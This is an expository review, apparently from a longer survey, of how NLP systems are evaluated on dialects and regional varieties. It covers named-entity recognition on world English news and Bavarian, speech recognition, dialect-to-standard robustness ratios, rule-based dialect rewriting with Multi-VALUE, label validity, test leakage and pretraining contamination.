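Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers work well on Global Englishes?*, tested how well taggers trained on British or American text find names in news from elsewhere. They gathered 1,075 English-language news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. A labelling company in Ghana marked the names, and reviewers checked them. Shan and colleagues then trained two versions of a tagger built on the pretrained model RoBERTa, one on CoNLL 2003, which they describe as British newswire, and the other on their own Worldwide corpus. The table gives F1, with the drops computed from unrounded scores.

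| Test text | Trained on CoNLL | Trained on Worldwide | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 92.5 | 75.7 | – | – |
| All Worldwide | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Asia | 85.2 | 92.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Latin America | 83.2 | 90.2 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Africa | 83.1 | 89.6 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Middle East | 82.8 | 88.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Indigenous | 76.1 | 86.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The Indigenous news has the largest drop by either measure. About 6 of its 16 points seem to come from the text being harder, since the Worldwide model also scores lowest there. The result comes from only about 17 test articles, a fifth of the 87 that Shan and colleagues collected. The target drops are probably somewhat too large in every region, because the Worldwide training set has 466,000 tokens and CoNLL's has only 204,000.

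Shan and colleagues give regional scores for nine models trained on CoNLL or OntoNotes, and all nine score lower on the Middle East than on Africa. According to the study's abstract, performance fell most in Oceania and Africa and was comparatively strong in Asia and the Middle East, but the scores do not support this ranking of the Middle East. The gap between Africa and the Middle East is only 0.4 points for the RoBERTa tagger but about 5 for CoreNLP, an older system that relies on spelling and neighbouring words. The Middle East does have the smallest target drop, so its low scores may be due more to difficult text than to unfamiliar names.

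Some individual errors show the effect of unfamiliar names. The CoNLL-trained model split *Yoon Suk-yeol*, the name of a South Korean president, into separate pieces. In a sentence about a prime minister's "attendance at Garma", it labelled *Garma*, an Indigenous Australian festival, as a location. When Shan and colleagues changed only that word, to *Thanksgiving*, the model gave the right label, so the unfamiliar name must have caused the error.

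### Controls for date and quantity

The CoNLL articles are also much older than the Worldwide ones. To see how much this mattered, Shan and colleagues added news from 2020, which Liu and Ritter had labelled in the CoNLL style, to the CoNLL training data. This raised the score on the Worldwide test set from 83.3 to 84.6. Adding the Worldwide training data instead raised it to 90.1, so the age of the articles seems to explain only a small part of the gap, although the two additions may have differed in size.

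Shan and colleagues ran a second experiment to control for the amount of training data. They tested on the Asian articles and added articles from the other regions to the training data, one region at a time.

| Training data | Tokens | Entity coverage (test names seen in training) | F1 on Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 204,000 | 31.7% | 85.2 |
| + Latin America | 308,000 | 35.5% | 87.8 |
| + Africa | 409,000 | 38.0% | 88.2 |
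| + Middle East | 469,000 | 41.0% | 88.1 |
| + Indigenous | 522,000 | 41.0% | 88.5 |
| CoNLL + Asia only | 352,000 | 55.2% | 90.4 |
| CoNLL + all Worldwide | 670,000 | 56.9% | 92.3 |

The Asian articles added 5.2 points, while the four other regions together added 3.3 with more than twice as much text. Data from the region being tested clearly helps more than data from elsewhere. But the Latin American articles alone added 2.6 points, and the next three regions together added less than one. The Latin American articles covered few additional Asian names, so they should have helped less if those names were the only obstacle. Perhaps a model can learn the Worldwide corpus's labelling rules from any part of it, and learns most of them from the first part it is trained on.

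The random split may also favour the models trained on local text. Shan and colleagues think it unlikely that an international story would appear in training through one region's press and in the test set through another's, because they looked for stories of regional interest. But regional stories can also run for weeks, so one article about a local election could fall in the training set and another in the test set. That would raise both the entity coverage and the score. Dividing the articles by outlet or by date would reduce this overlap.

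### Currencies, organisations and the word "the"

Shan and colleagues based their guidelines on OntoNotes's, then merged their nine types of name into CoNLL's four: persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous. The merged labels still differ from CoNLL's in places. CoNLL marks *A$* and *US$* as miscellaneous names but leaves yen, zlotys and lei unmarked, while the Worldwide corpus marks all currencies. The CoNLL-trained model missed hundreds of currency mentions, including rupees and baht, in line with its training data.

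Currencies make up about 3% of the names in the Worldwide test set. If a model with equal precision and recall missed every one, its F1 would fall by a little over one point. Missed currencies can therefore explain only a small part of the nine-point source drop.

The reverse test points to a larger mismatch. These are the scores by type for the RoBERTa model trained on Worldwide:

| Type of name | Tested on Worldwide | Tested on CoNLL | Source drop |
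|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 96.0 | 94.9 | 1.1 |
| Locations | 91.4 | 73.0 | 18.5 |
| Miscellaneous | 84.8 | 65.2 | 19.7 |
| Organisations | 86.6 | 63.1 | 23.5 |

If this model were simply unfamiliar with British names, its scores on persons should have fallen too. Annotators rarely disagree about what counts as a person, but whether they label a name as a place or an organisation depends on their guidelines. CoNLL also contains many sports results, in which a city name often stands for a team, and a model that labelled those names as places would lose points on both types. That loss would be due partly to labelling differences and partly to genre.

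Shan and colleagues report RoBERTa's scores by entity type only for the move from Worldwide to CoNLL, so these scores don't show whether unfamiliar names were an obstacle for the CoNLL-trained model. For CoreNLP, they report both directions. Its score on persons fell from 94.1 to 76.3 when it moved from CoNLL to Worldwide, so unfamiliar names were a serious obstacle for that system.

Scores for models trained on OntoNotes dropped even more on the Worldwide test set, by about 15 points with RoBERTa. OntoNotes often includes *the* in a name, as in "the White House", and the Worldwide corpus rarely does. When Shan and colleagues trained on both corpora, the score on Worldwide was 2.5 points lower than with Worldwide alone. Adding CoNLL in the same way lowered the score by only 0.1 points. More training data should not lower the score by itself, so conflicting labels are a likely reason.

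### Dialect and genre in Bavarian

The Worldwide articles differ from CoNLL mainly in their names, while Bavarian differs from standard German in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. *Sebastian, Basti, Wastl?!* (2024) presents a dataset with names labelled in 76,000 tokens of Bavarian Wikipedia and 86,000 of Bavarian tweets. Bavarian speakers often put the surname first (*Dreßen Thomas*) and shorten *Sebastian* to *Wastl*. A model may also mistake an unfamiliar ordinary noun such as *Haisl* ("house") for a name, because German capitalises all nouns.

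The team mapped all labels to one set of four types and compared the two Bavarian corpora with German Wikipedia, news and tweets. They could then change the dialect while keeping the genre the same, or the reverse. In-domain F1 was 72.9 on Bavarian Wikipedia, 77.6 on Bavarian tweets, 85.7 on German Wikipedia and 88.4 on German news.

| Training text → test text | What changes | Transferred F1 | Source drop | Target drop |
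|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian Wikipedia → German Wikipedia | Dialect | 71.6 | 1.3 | 14.1 |
| German Wikipedia → Bavarian Wikipedia | Dialect | 57.5 | 28.2 | 15.5 |
| Bavarian Wikipedia → Bavarian tweets | Genre | 35.3 | 37.6 | 42.2 |
| Bavarian tweets → Bavarian Wikipedia | Genre | 60.1 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| German news → German Wikipedia | Genre | 78.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |

The source drop is close to zero when moving from Bavarian to German and very large in the other direction, but the target drops are nearly the same, at 14 and 15 points. The Bavarian model's source drop is small only because German Wikipedia is easier and the model's score on Bavarian was already low. The Bavarian training set was also about a quarter the size of the German one, which may account for much of the Bavarian model's target drop. Size cannot explain the German model's target drop, because that model had far more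 training data than the Bavarian model that beat it.

The move from Bavarian Wikipedia to Bavarian tweets caused by far the largest loss, although the dialect stayed the same. The tweets are not much harder for people, since two annotators agreed with an F1 of 87.6 on the tweets and 90.5 on Wikipedia. Labelling probably contributes to the loss, because annotators marked hashtags and emojis as names where appropriate (a German flag counts as a location), and a model trained on Wikipedia has had little chance to learn this.

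The way the team collected the tweets may also contribute to the 42-point target drop. They started from 17 known Bavarian-speaking users and added those users' friends, so names such as *Gela*, *Michi* and *Gitte* recur constantly. If the same circle of friends appears in both training and test data, a model can raise its in-domain score of 77.6 by memorising their names. The drop would then exaggerate the difficulty of moving between genres. Holding out whole groups of friends would show how large this effect is.

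German tweets transferred to Bavarian tweets about as poorly as Bavarian Wikipedia did, with an F1 of 37.3. Even this comparison does not keep genre entirely constant, because the German tweets are mostly about trains and traffic, and the names that appear most often in them are railway lines.

### Scores for individual dialects

In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of the language model Llama 2, using only text in the standard variety. They then tested the classifiers on dialects of German, Italian and Arabic. Intent classification means recognising what a user wants from a digital assistant, such as setting an alarm. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

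| Task | Standard variety | Dialects |
|---|---|---|
| German intents | 94.2 | South Tyrolean 67.6, Bavarian 62.8, Swiss German 53.0 |
| Italian intents | 93.0 | Neapolitan 70.4 |
| Arabic topics | 77.5 | Seven dialects, from Moroccan 67.6 to Mesopotamian 76.5 |
| Arabic sentiment | 81.7 | Seven dialects, from Algerian 41.1 to Lebanese 65.7 |

In the two Arabic tasks, the average dialect scored 4 points below Modern Standard Arabic on topics and 27 points below it on sentiment. The topic data consist of parallel translations, so every dialect has the same content. The sentiment data come from separate projects on subjects such as Saudi banks and services in Lebanon, each with its own annotation scheme, which Srivastava and Chiang mapped to "positive" and "negative". Differences in subject and labelling may therefore cause much of the sentiment gap. Sentiment accuracy on Algerian was 41%,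 below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

The topic data have the opposite fault, because the test sets for three dialects (Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Najdi) overlap heavily with the one for Modern Standard Arabic. When Srivastava and Chiang left out these three, the dialect average fell from 73.9 to 72.2, and the gap between the dialects and Modern Standard Arabic grew by almost half.

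Small or poor test sets can also make scores differ between dialects. In the same study, name recognition scored 64.1 on Bavarian and 31.6 on Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne, with about 100 test examples for each. The labels come from WikiANN, a dataset built automatically from Wikipedia. According to *Sebastian, Basti, Wastl?!*, WikiANN's Bavarian sentences average about five tokens, and half of them are just links. A model that does well on these sentences may do much worse on running text.

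Spelling seems to account for part of the drop in intent-classification accuracy on German dialects. Srivastava and Chiang gave Llama 2 extra training on standard text with random spelling errors, and its average accuracy on the dialects rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% after the same amount of extra training on clean text. On standard German, both versions scored 95.5%. The model had mainly become less dependent on exact spelling, since the extra text was not chosen for its dialect.

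The ranking of national varieties of English can depend on how the evaluator defines the task. Srirag and colleagues trained and tested separate models on reviews from each country, so their scores measure how difficult each variety is, not how well a model transfers between varieties. When the task was to separate one-star from five-star reviews, Indian English (95.0) scored higher than American English (93.5). With two-star and four-star reviews, American English had the highest score (86.5) and Indian English the lowest (75.6).

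Label proportions may explain this reversal. Among the two- and four-star reviews, two-star reviews make up 32% of the American set but only 15% of the Indian set, and the score weights both classes equally. On actual transfer, the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) cites BESSTIE, a benchmark of English varieties. Models did worse when transferred from varieties such as British English to varieties such as Indian English, especially at detecting sarcasm.

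### One recording, two transcripts

People mostly speak dialects rather than write them, and unfamiliar spelling doesn't affect speech models. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2026), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, compared written and spoken input on 412 requests to a digital assistant. One native speaker of both German and Bavarian recorded every request in both varieties, so the recordings don't differ in voice or microphone. None of the training data came from this speaker.

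The models were trained only on standard German. On German requests, text models averaged 81.8% and speech models 70.6%. On Bavarian requests, speech models did better, averaging 60.8% to the text models' 58.8%. A developer choosing by the German scores would therefore have picked text models, which did worse on Bavarian. The test used a single speaker, so we can't tell how much the result would vary from one Bavarian speaker to another. The German and Bavarian sentences are also separate translations from English, so they sometimes differ in phrasing as well as dialect.

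A speech recogniser's score depends heavily on which transcript counts as correct. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Blaschke and colleagues ran the widely used recogniser Whisper large-v3 on recordings in eight Swiss German dialects. Its word error rate was 75.0% against transcripts in dialect spelling and 24.1% against the same sentences in standard German. Whisper tends to turn dialect into standard German, which is useful for subtitles but is an error for a linguist who wants to know what the speaker said.

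Standard spelling does not help when the word is unknown to the model. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) sorts Whisper's output by how the dialect differs from standard German. Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that are identical in both, and 75% of those that differ in pronunciation or word form. Where the dialect uses a different word altogether, it made errors in 63% of cases.

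Error rates can differ between dialects even when each has the same amount of training data. *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023) reports clear and consistent differences between three dialects of Irish for speech recognisers trained on equal shares of all three. An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a particular dialect. The winning system in a 2025 Arabic competition had an average word error rate of 35.7%, but *Munsit at NADI 2025 Shared Task 2* (2025) reports rates of 20.7% for Jordanian and 44.6% for Yemeni.

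### The dialect-to-standard ratio

Several studies summarise a dialect test as a single ratio. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, define robustness as

R = S_dialect / S_standard

where S is the model's score on each kind of input. A ratio of 1 means that the model does equally well on both. They prefer this to the difference in points, which depends on how well the model does on standard input. A fall from 90 to 80 and a fall from 20 to 10 are both ten points, but the second halves the score.

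The models translated 20 Japanese dialects into English. The table shows BLEU scores for two of the systems, given spoken input from one half of the corpus. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Language model in the system | Standard Japanese | Dialects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.5 | 20.6 | 0.70 |
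| LLMJP | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0.78 |

LLMJP has the better ratio, but Llama translates the dialects better, doing as well on them as LLMJP does on standard Japanese. Mizumoto and colleagues warn that a low standard score can make a model look more robust than it is. The ratio removes one kind of dependence on the baseline, but a model can still improve its ratio by getting worse at the standard language.

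Blaschke and colleagues' results contain a similar case. They tested the same text models on a second set of requests, which came from the same collection as the training data.

| Test set | German | Bavarian | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 93.1% | 59.7% | 33.4 | 0.64 |
| Different collection | 81.8% | 58.8% | 23.0 | 0.72 |

The models scored about the same on Bavarian in both sets. They look more robust on the second only because switching to that collection had already lowered their German scores. Among the speech models, mHuBERT had the smallest gap between German and Bavarian accuracy, 6.1 points, and a Bavarian-to-German ratio of 0.90. Whisper large-v3 had a slightly lower ratio, 0.88, but was more accurate on Bavarian, at 72.5% compared with 53.6% for mHuBERT.

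The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. In the Arabic sentiment test, the scores of 81.7% and 54.5% give a ratio of 0.67, which suggests that two thirds of the ability survives. If we assume that guessing gives 50%, as on a two-way task, and subtract this from both scores, the ratio falls to 4.5/31.7, or 0.14. The ratio also changes with the measure. For the Llama translations in the table, it is 0.70 with BLEU but 0.92 with BLEURT, which compares meaning and gives even weak translations a fairly high score. Ratios from different measures or tasks are therefore not comparable.

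The ratio of dialect to standard performance is reliable only if the two sets of recordings are otherwise comparable. The Japanese corpus had no recordings of the standard sentences, so Mizumoto and colleagues produced them with a speech synthesiser, while real people had recorded the dialects. For some dialects the ratio was well above 1, as if the models understood dialect better than standard Japanese. Mizumoto and colleagues attributed this to the synthetic voice.

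## Test sets made by rewriting standard text into dialect

An evaluator can make a dialect test set by using a program to rewrite each item of a labelled standard-language test set according to the dialect's grammar, keeping the original labels. The topic, names and most of the vocabulary stay the same, so a drop in score from the original set has fewer possible causes than a drop on real dialect text. The drawback is that no speaker of the dialect wrote the test items.

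### Three rules applied to one sentence

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) rewrites standard English into dialect, using rules for 189 grammatical features across 50 varieties of English. The features come from eWAVE, an online atlas in which linguists record how common each feature is in each variety. The program identifies the parts of speech and dependencies in a sentence, then finds where features of the chosen dialect could occur. It always applies obligatory features, and applies rare ones 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time.

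The table shows three of the rules, in simplified form, applied one after another to an invented sentence.

| Rule | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | There is a driver who fixes the bus himself. |
| *It* replaces *there* | It's a driver who fixes the bus himself. |
| Present-tense verbs lose their *-s* | It's a driver who fix the bus himself. |
| *Himself* becomes *hisself* | It's a driver who fix the bus hisself. |

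The answer to whether a driver fixes the bus is yes in every version of the sentence. If one dialect feature were obligatory (probability 1), another in between (0.6) and a third rare (0.3), all three would appear together in 1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of rewrites. Other rules rearrange whole phrases, such as one for Colloquial Singapore English that turns "The cat was chased by the dog" into "The cat give the dog chase".

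Ziems and colleagues left out dialect vocabulary because it follows no general rules. Unfamiliar names therefore cannot explain a drop in scores on this test, though they did cause tagging errors on news from other regions. Like HANS, a set of misleading inference pairs, the test isolates one kind of difficulty, which here is grammar.

### Measuring both drops on the same questions

Ziems and colleagues rewrote the questions in CoQA, a test in which models answer questions about a passage, and left the passages in standard English. They also rewrote the training questions so they could train a RoBERTa model for each dialect. RoBERTa scored an F1 of 81.8 when trained and tested on standard English questions.

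| Test dialect | Trained on standard | Trained on the dialect | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 81.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 81.1 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 80.2 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Both training sets contain the same questions and answers, a control that comparisons between real domains rarely have. The target drops are almost as large as the source drops, so the rewritten questions are not much harder in themselves. The standard model does worse on them mainly because it was not trained on this grammar. Ziems and colleagues suspect that much of the Singapore drop comes from two frequent changes, missing prepositions and the use of *one* to introduce relative clauses. The Chicano drop is tiny partly because the rules changed only 22%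 of the questions, compared with 85% for Indian English.

### Fifty versions of the same disinformation

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used these rules to test 16 disinformation detectors. They rewrote texts from nine benchmarks of political claims, health claims and social media rumours into 50 dialects, which gave 194,960 items after filtering. But the versions in almost every dialect come from the same 4,247 texts, so the corpus contains far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated texts would.

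The filter compares each rewrite with its original, using several automatic measures of meaning and wording. It removed 6.3% of the rewrites, some because they had barely changed. It kept 99.5% of the Hong Kong English texts but only 71.4% of the Chicano English ones. Lucas and colleagues suggest that measures developed on standard English wrongly penalise subtle dialect features as errors. A simpler explanation is that the Chicano rules often leave a text unchanged, as they did with most CoQA questions. Neither explanation fits Philippine English, which has many dialect features but a pass rate of only 74.7%. If the filter mainly removes unchanged texts, the remaining texts overstate how often Chicano writing differs from standard English.

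Most of the detectors trained on standard English lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on dialect versions of human-written texts, but their scores held steady or rose on dialect versions of machine-written texts. Lucas and colleagues think these detectors rely on traces of machine generation that survive the rewriting. However, the dialect features came from rules applied after the texts were written, so the result may not hold when a language model writes in dialect from the start.

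One detector, CT-BERT, scored 11.4 points higher on the human-written texts after they were rewritten into dialect. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its pretraining data, which was tweets about COVID-19, and the news articles in the test. That mismatch could explain a low score on the original articles, but it doesn't explain why rewriting them into dialect would raise the score.

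The next table compares detectors on dialect text after different kinds of training. The last column gives the average score when a detector is trained on one dialect and tested on another.

| Detector | Trained on standard | Trained on many dialects | Average over dialect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (multilingual) | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| BERT-large (English) | 97.2 | 96.9 | – |
| RoBERTa-large (English) | 87.3 | 97.1 | – |
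| XLM-R (multilingual) | 83.3 | 85.4 | 39.8 |
| dEFEND (older neural model) | 94.8 | 88.6 | 88.1 |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, did worst. BERT-large, which was pretrained only on English, did as well as mDeBERTa after training on standard text. These results count against the conclusion by Lucas and colleagues that multilingual pretraining makes a detector robust to dialect. They contrast mDeBERTa with "monolingual models like RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa", although their own list of models shows that XLM-RoBERTa is multilingual.

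RoBERTa's failure may have little to do with dialect grammar. It scored 96.3 on human-written dialect text and 99.5 on machine-written dialect text, and failed only when the two were mixed. XLM-R's average of 39.8 is close to the score of about 33 that a detector would get by giving every text the same label, if the two labels are equally common. Both patterns could come from unstable training. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the failures persist.

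In 27,020 of the 31,189 errors that Lucas and colleagues attribute to dialect, detectors flagged a truthful text as false. In the other 4,169, they missed a false one. Six language models that judged the texts without task-specific training did much worse, and the best of them, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 78.3 on dialect text. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

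### One grammatical feature at a time

Because each rule works separately, an experimenter can find out which dialect features lower a system's performance. Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, did this for commands to digital assistants. They wrote 18 rules for German and took 118 for Urban African American English from Multi-VALUE. The systems had to recognise the user's intent and fill slots, which means marking details such as the artist in "Play the song by Eddie Vinson". Artemova and colleagues trained six multilingual models on English commands and tested them on four datasets.

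| Test language and task | Original score | Average loss, one rule | Loss, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| German intents (accuracy) | 76.4 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| German slots (F1) | 69.4 | 2.8 | 21.6 |
| English intents (accuracy) | 90.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| English slots (F1) | 89.8 | 9.9 | 49.4 |

A model can often recognise an intent from one or two words, such as *play* and *song*, which most grammatical changes leave intact. To fill a slot, it has to find exactly where a name or phrase begins and ends. In German, changes to word order and discourse particles hurt slot filling most. When *Angela Merkel* became *Merkel Angela*, models often marked two people instead of one. In English, changes to tense and aspect were the most harmful.

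Reversing names was also the German rule most likely to change the predicted intent. Replacing a command such as *räum auf* ("tidy up") with *tu aufräumen* (literally "do tidy up") caused model errors more often than shortening *habe* ("have") to *hab*, although the two rules affected similar numbers of sentences. On one dataset, six of the 18 rules never changed the predicted intent. A feature's effect also depends on the topic. Changing the prepositions for "to" and "in" mattered mainly in questions about flights, where the prepositions distinguish a destination from a stopover.

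Much of the German slot loss occurs because the models learned the task only from English. On the three datasets with German training data, models trained on it lost an average of 6.3 points of slot F1 under all 18 rules, compared with about 21 points for the models trained on English. The loss on intents was the same, at 4.6 points. Developers who can train on standard German therefore have less reason to worry about these features.

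The test that applies all the rules at once also doesn't match how anyone speaks. The 18 German features come from different regions and, according to Artemova and colleagues, do not simulate any one dialect. Two native speakers rated the naturalness of 200 rewritten sentences, giving averages of 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5. For one verb-order rule, their averages were 1 and 5. The speaker who averaged 5 knew the construction from the linguistic literature, while the other first learned of it from an explanation before the task.

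### Do rules make dialect too hard or too easy?

A program may insert dialect features more densely than people use them. Ziems and colleagues tested this by asking speakers of Indian and Chicano English to correct or remove bad changes in the rewritten CoQA questions. The standard RoBERTa model scored 76.1 on the uncorrected Indian English questions and 77.7 on the corrected ones. The rules had therefore exaggerated the drop from standard English, making it 5.7 points instead of 4.1. For Chicano English, the two scores differed by only 0.1 points.

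This check can identify features that do not belong in the dialect, but it is poor at identifying missing ones. The speakers started from the program's output and saw only questions it had changed, so they had little opportunity to add their own expressions.

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) had thirteen speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 problems in logic, mathematics, programming and planning to sound natural in their dialect. They also rewrote the standard problems with Multi-VALUE's rules at several densities. For four of the five models they compared, even the densest rules generally lowered performance much less than the human rewrites did. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, the smaller of the two open models.

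Ziems and colleagues treat a score on rewritten text as a lower limit on how well a model does with real dialect, while Lucas and colleagues expect real dialect to cause larger drops than their rewritten text does. The two experiments with speakers seem to support one side each, but they measured different things. Speakers who corrected rewritten text mostly removed dialect features, while those who rewrote text freely added language that the rules don't cover. Among the best markers of the human rewrites were phrases that no grammatical rule produces, such as *wrap it up* for "encode the answer".

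Free rewriting also changes more than dialect. Lin and colleagues allowed fillers, and some rewrites add chatty asides or explanations. The extra drop may therefore come partly from the informal style. Asking the same people to also write an informal version in standard English would separate the two effects.

The drop also varied greatly by task. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 83% to 72% overall, but on the planning problems it fell from 78% to 31%. Those problems are a fifth of the test but account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's overall drop. When Lin and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, its planning score on the dialect version was 66%.

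Grammatical rules also leave out spelling. Srivastava and Chiang improved a Llama 2 model's performance on German dialects by giving it extra training on misspelt text. They also compared artificial spelling changes with real dialect writing, and found that the artificial changes broadly reproduced the way dialect spellings make a model break words into unfamiliar pieces. An evaluator could combine such changes with grammatical rules, although the test set would still lack local words and phrases.

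### What native speakers checked

Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects judge about 19,000 pairs of original and rewritten sentences. They report accuracy for 92 of the 189 rules. Of these, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. But 29 of the 72 spoke Chicano English and only one spoke Urban African American English, the variety used in Artemova and colleagues' English test.

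A rewritten sentence can sound unnatural even when each rule is highly accurate. The speakers accepted 83% of the questions rewritten into Chicano English and 66% of those rewritten into Indian English, which contain more changes. If each change were 95% likely to be right, all the changes in a question with eight would be right 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues used a language model to compare the changes in their corpus with the atlas. The model matched valid features to only about 20% of the changes in human-written texts and 10% in machine-written ones. This is hard to reconcile with the speakers' judgements. The model may be bad at identifying dialect features, or the rules may work less well on news and tweets than on short questions. Speakers would have to check a sample of the disinformation corpus to find out why the results differ.

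### Labels that no longer fit

Rewriting a sentence in dialect can preserve its meaning but make its label wrong. In *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English*, Nguyen, Joshi and Salim (2025) applied Multi-VALUE to two tasks where this risk is very different: judging whether a review is positive, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA, where a score of 0 is chance level).

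| Test version | Sentiment | CoLA, trained on standard | CoLA, trained on the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 49.4 | – |
| Indian | 87.5 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Nigerian | 88.0 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Singaporean | 86.4 | 5.5 | 13.0 |

The CoLA labels record what is grammatical in standard English. A rewriting rule can turn a sentence labelled "grammatical" into one like "He speak English", which is correct in several dialects but not in standard English, and the sentence keeps its label. Training on the dialect version helped only for Singaporean English, and even there the score stayed far below 49. After the rewriting, the labels probably no longer follow a clear pattern that a model could learn.

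Slot filling has a related problem because its labels belong to individual words, so when a rule moves or inserts words, the program must also move the labels correctly. On Artemova and colleagues' flight questions, models trained on German lost an average of 5.0 points with a single rule applied but 4.6 with all 18 applied together. Grammar alone is unlikely to explain the smaller loss with all 18 rules, which might come from errors in moving the labels or a difference in how the scores were averaged.

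### Near-copies of the training text

Rewriting also makes it easy to leak test texts into the training data. If an evaluator splits the dialect versions of each text at random, nearly every test item will have a near-copy in training, just as nearly every test speaker in the Finnish dialect corpus also appeared in training. A detector could then score well on a supposedly new dialect by recognising claims it had already seen, without being able to process the dialect's grammar.

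The remedy is to divide the original texts before rewriting them, so that all versions of a text stay on the same side of the split. Ziems and colleagues did this by rewriting CoQA's existing training and development sets. In a test across pairs of dialects, the evaluator also has to hold out the source texts, because holding out only a dialect leaves the same claims in the training data.

### Training and testing with the same rules

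Even with separate texts, a model trained on a program's output can learn the program's habits. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured this for five Korean dialects. Han trained one version of a language model on real dialect text and others on text that a program had rewritten using a list of dialect markers. The recovery rate is the share of the real data's benefit that the artificial data provides:

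recovery = (S_artificial − S_base) / (S_real − S_base)

Here S is the score after each kind of training, and S_base is the score before any of it. The best version trained on artificial text had these recovery rates:

| Ability | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Naming the dialect's region | 91.2% |
| Turning dialect into standard Korean | 63.7% |
| Writing dialect, compared with a person's version | 72.4% |
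| Writing dialect, by density of known markers | 92.3% |
| Writing dialect, by match of markers to the region | 119.3% |

The last measure, on which artificial text seems better than real text, counted only markers that the rewriting program could produce. Han then removed a fifth of the markers from the rewriting rules and scored the model on just those. Recovery on marker density fell to 8.1%, compared with 91.8% for a model whose training rules had included them. Scores on the three measures that did not use the marker list did not fall. The model had learned particular markers and hardly generalised to others.

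The same effect could inflate the benefit of dialect training in Multi-VALUE. Training on rewritten text raised RoBERTa's score by 4.2 points on the Indian English questions as the program wrote them, and by 2.8 points on the versions that speakers had corrected. Two thirds of the benefit therefore remained after the corrections, although the corrected questions still contain many of the program's changes.

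### Understanding dialect and writing it

Most of these tests check whether a model answers dialect input correctly, not whether it can reply in the same dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three families of language models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. After fine-tuning the models on text rewritten with Multi-VALUE, they compared three methods of further training. GRPO and GSPO reward the model directly for using features from the eWAVE atlas, while DPO teaches it to prefer a dialect answer to a standard one.

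The further training made mostly small and inconsistent differences on benchmarks of dialect input, but it changed the models' writing more visibly. GRPO's output had the highest density of atlas features, as measured by the classifier that supplied its reward, but human judges found it the least dialectal. Two judges familiar with each variety chose the most dialectal of three answers. They picked DPO's about half the time for Indian and Northern British English, while their votes for Australian English were spread almost evenly. Agreement between the judges was modest, and they assessed only one of the three model families.

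Painter and colleagues point out that linguists built the atlas to record which features exist in a variety, not which ones make a sentence sound like that variety. Many features occur in several varieties, and some suit only certain situations. A model can therefore get a high reward for using features that no speaker would combine in one reply.

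## Pretrained models and text already seen in pretraining

Most recent systems in these experiments start from a language model pretrained on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and are then trained on labelled examples. A held-out split controls only the labelled examples. Suppose an evaluator trains a name tagger on German news and tests it on Bavarian Wikipedia. The labelled training data contain no Bavarian, but the pretraining text may well include all the test articles. If the score hardly drops, the tagger may have generalised from German, or the base model may have learned some Bavarian in pretraining.

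### Labels, text and similar text

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes exposure to a benchmark's labels from exposure to its raw text. For held-out domains and dialects, exposure to similar text also matters.

| What the model saw in pretraining | Example | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| The test text with its labels | A public file of the Bavarian sentences with the names marked | Accuracy on any new text |
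| The test text alone | The same Wikipedia articles, unmarked | Accuracy on unread text, if reading it helped |
| Similar text | Other writing in Bavarian | Generalisation to a dialect the model has never met |

Similar text in the pretraining data does the least damage. The score is still a fair estimate of how well the model will work for people who write in Bavarian, however the model learned the dialect. But the score is no longer evidence that training on German is enough to handle Bavarian.

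A model's pretraining data may also include the annotation guidelines, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* treats this as a separate kind of exposure. Such a model could follow the test corpus's rules without having seen any of its labels, so labelling mismatch would lower its score less.

### How much each kind raises a score

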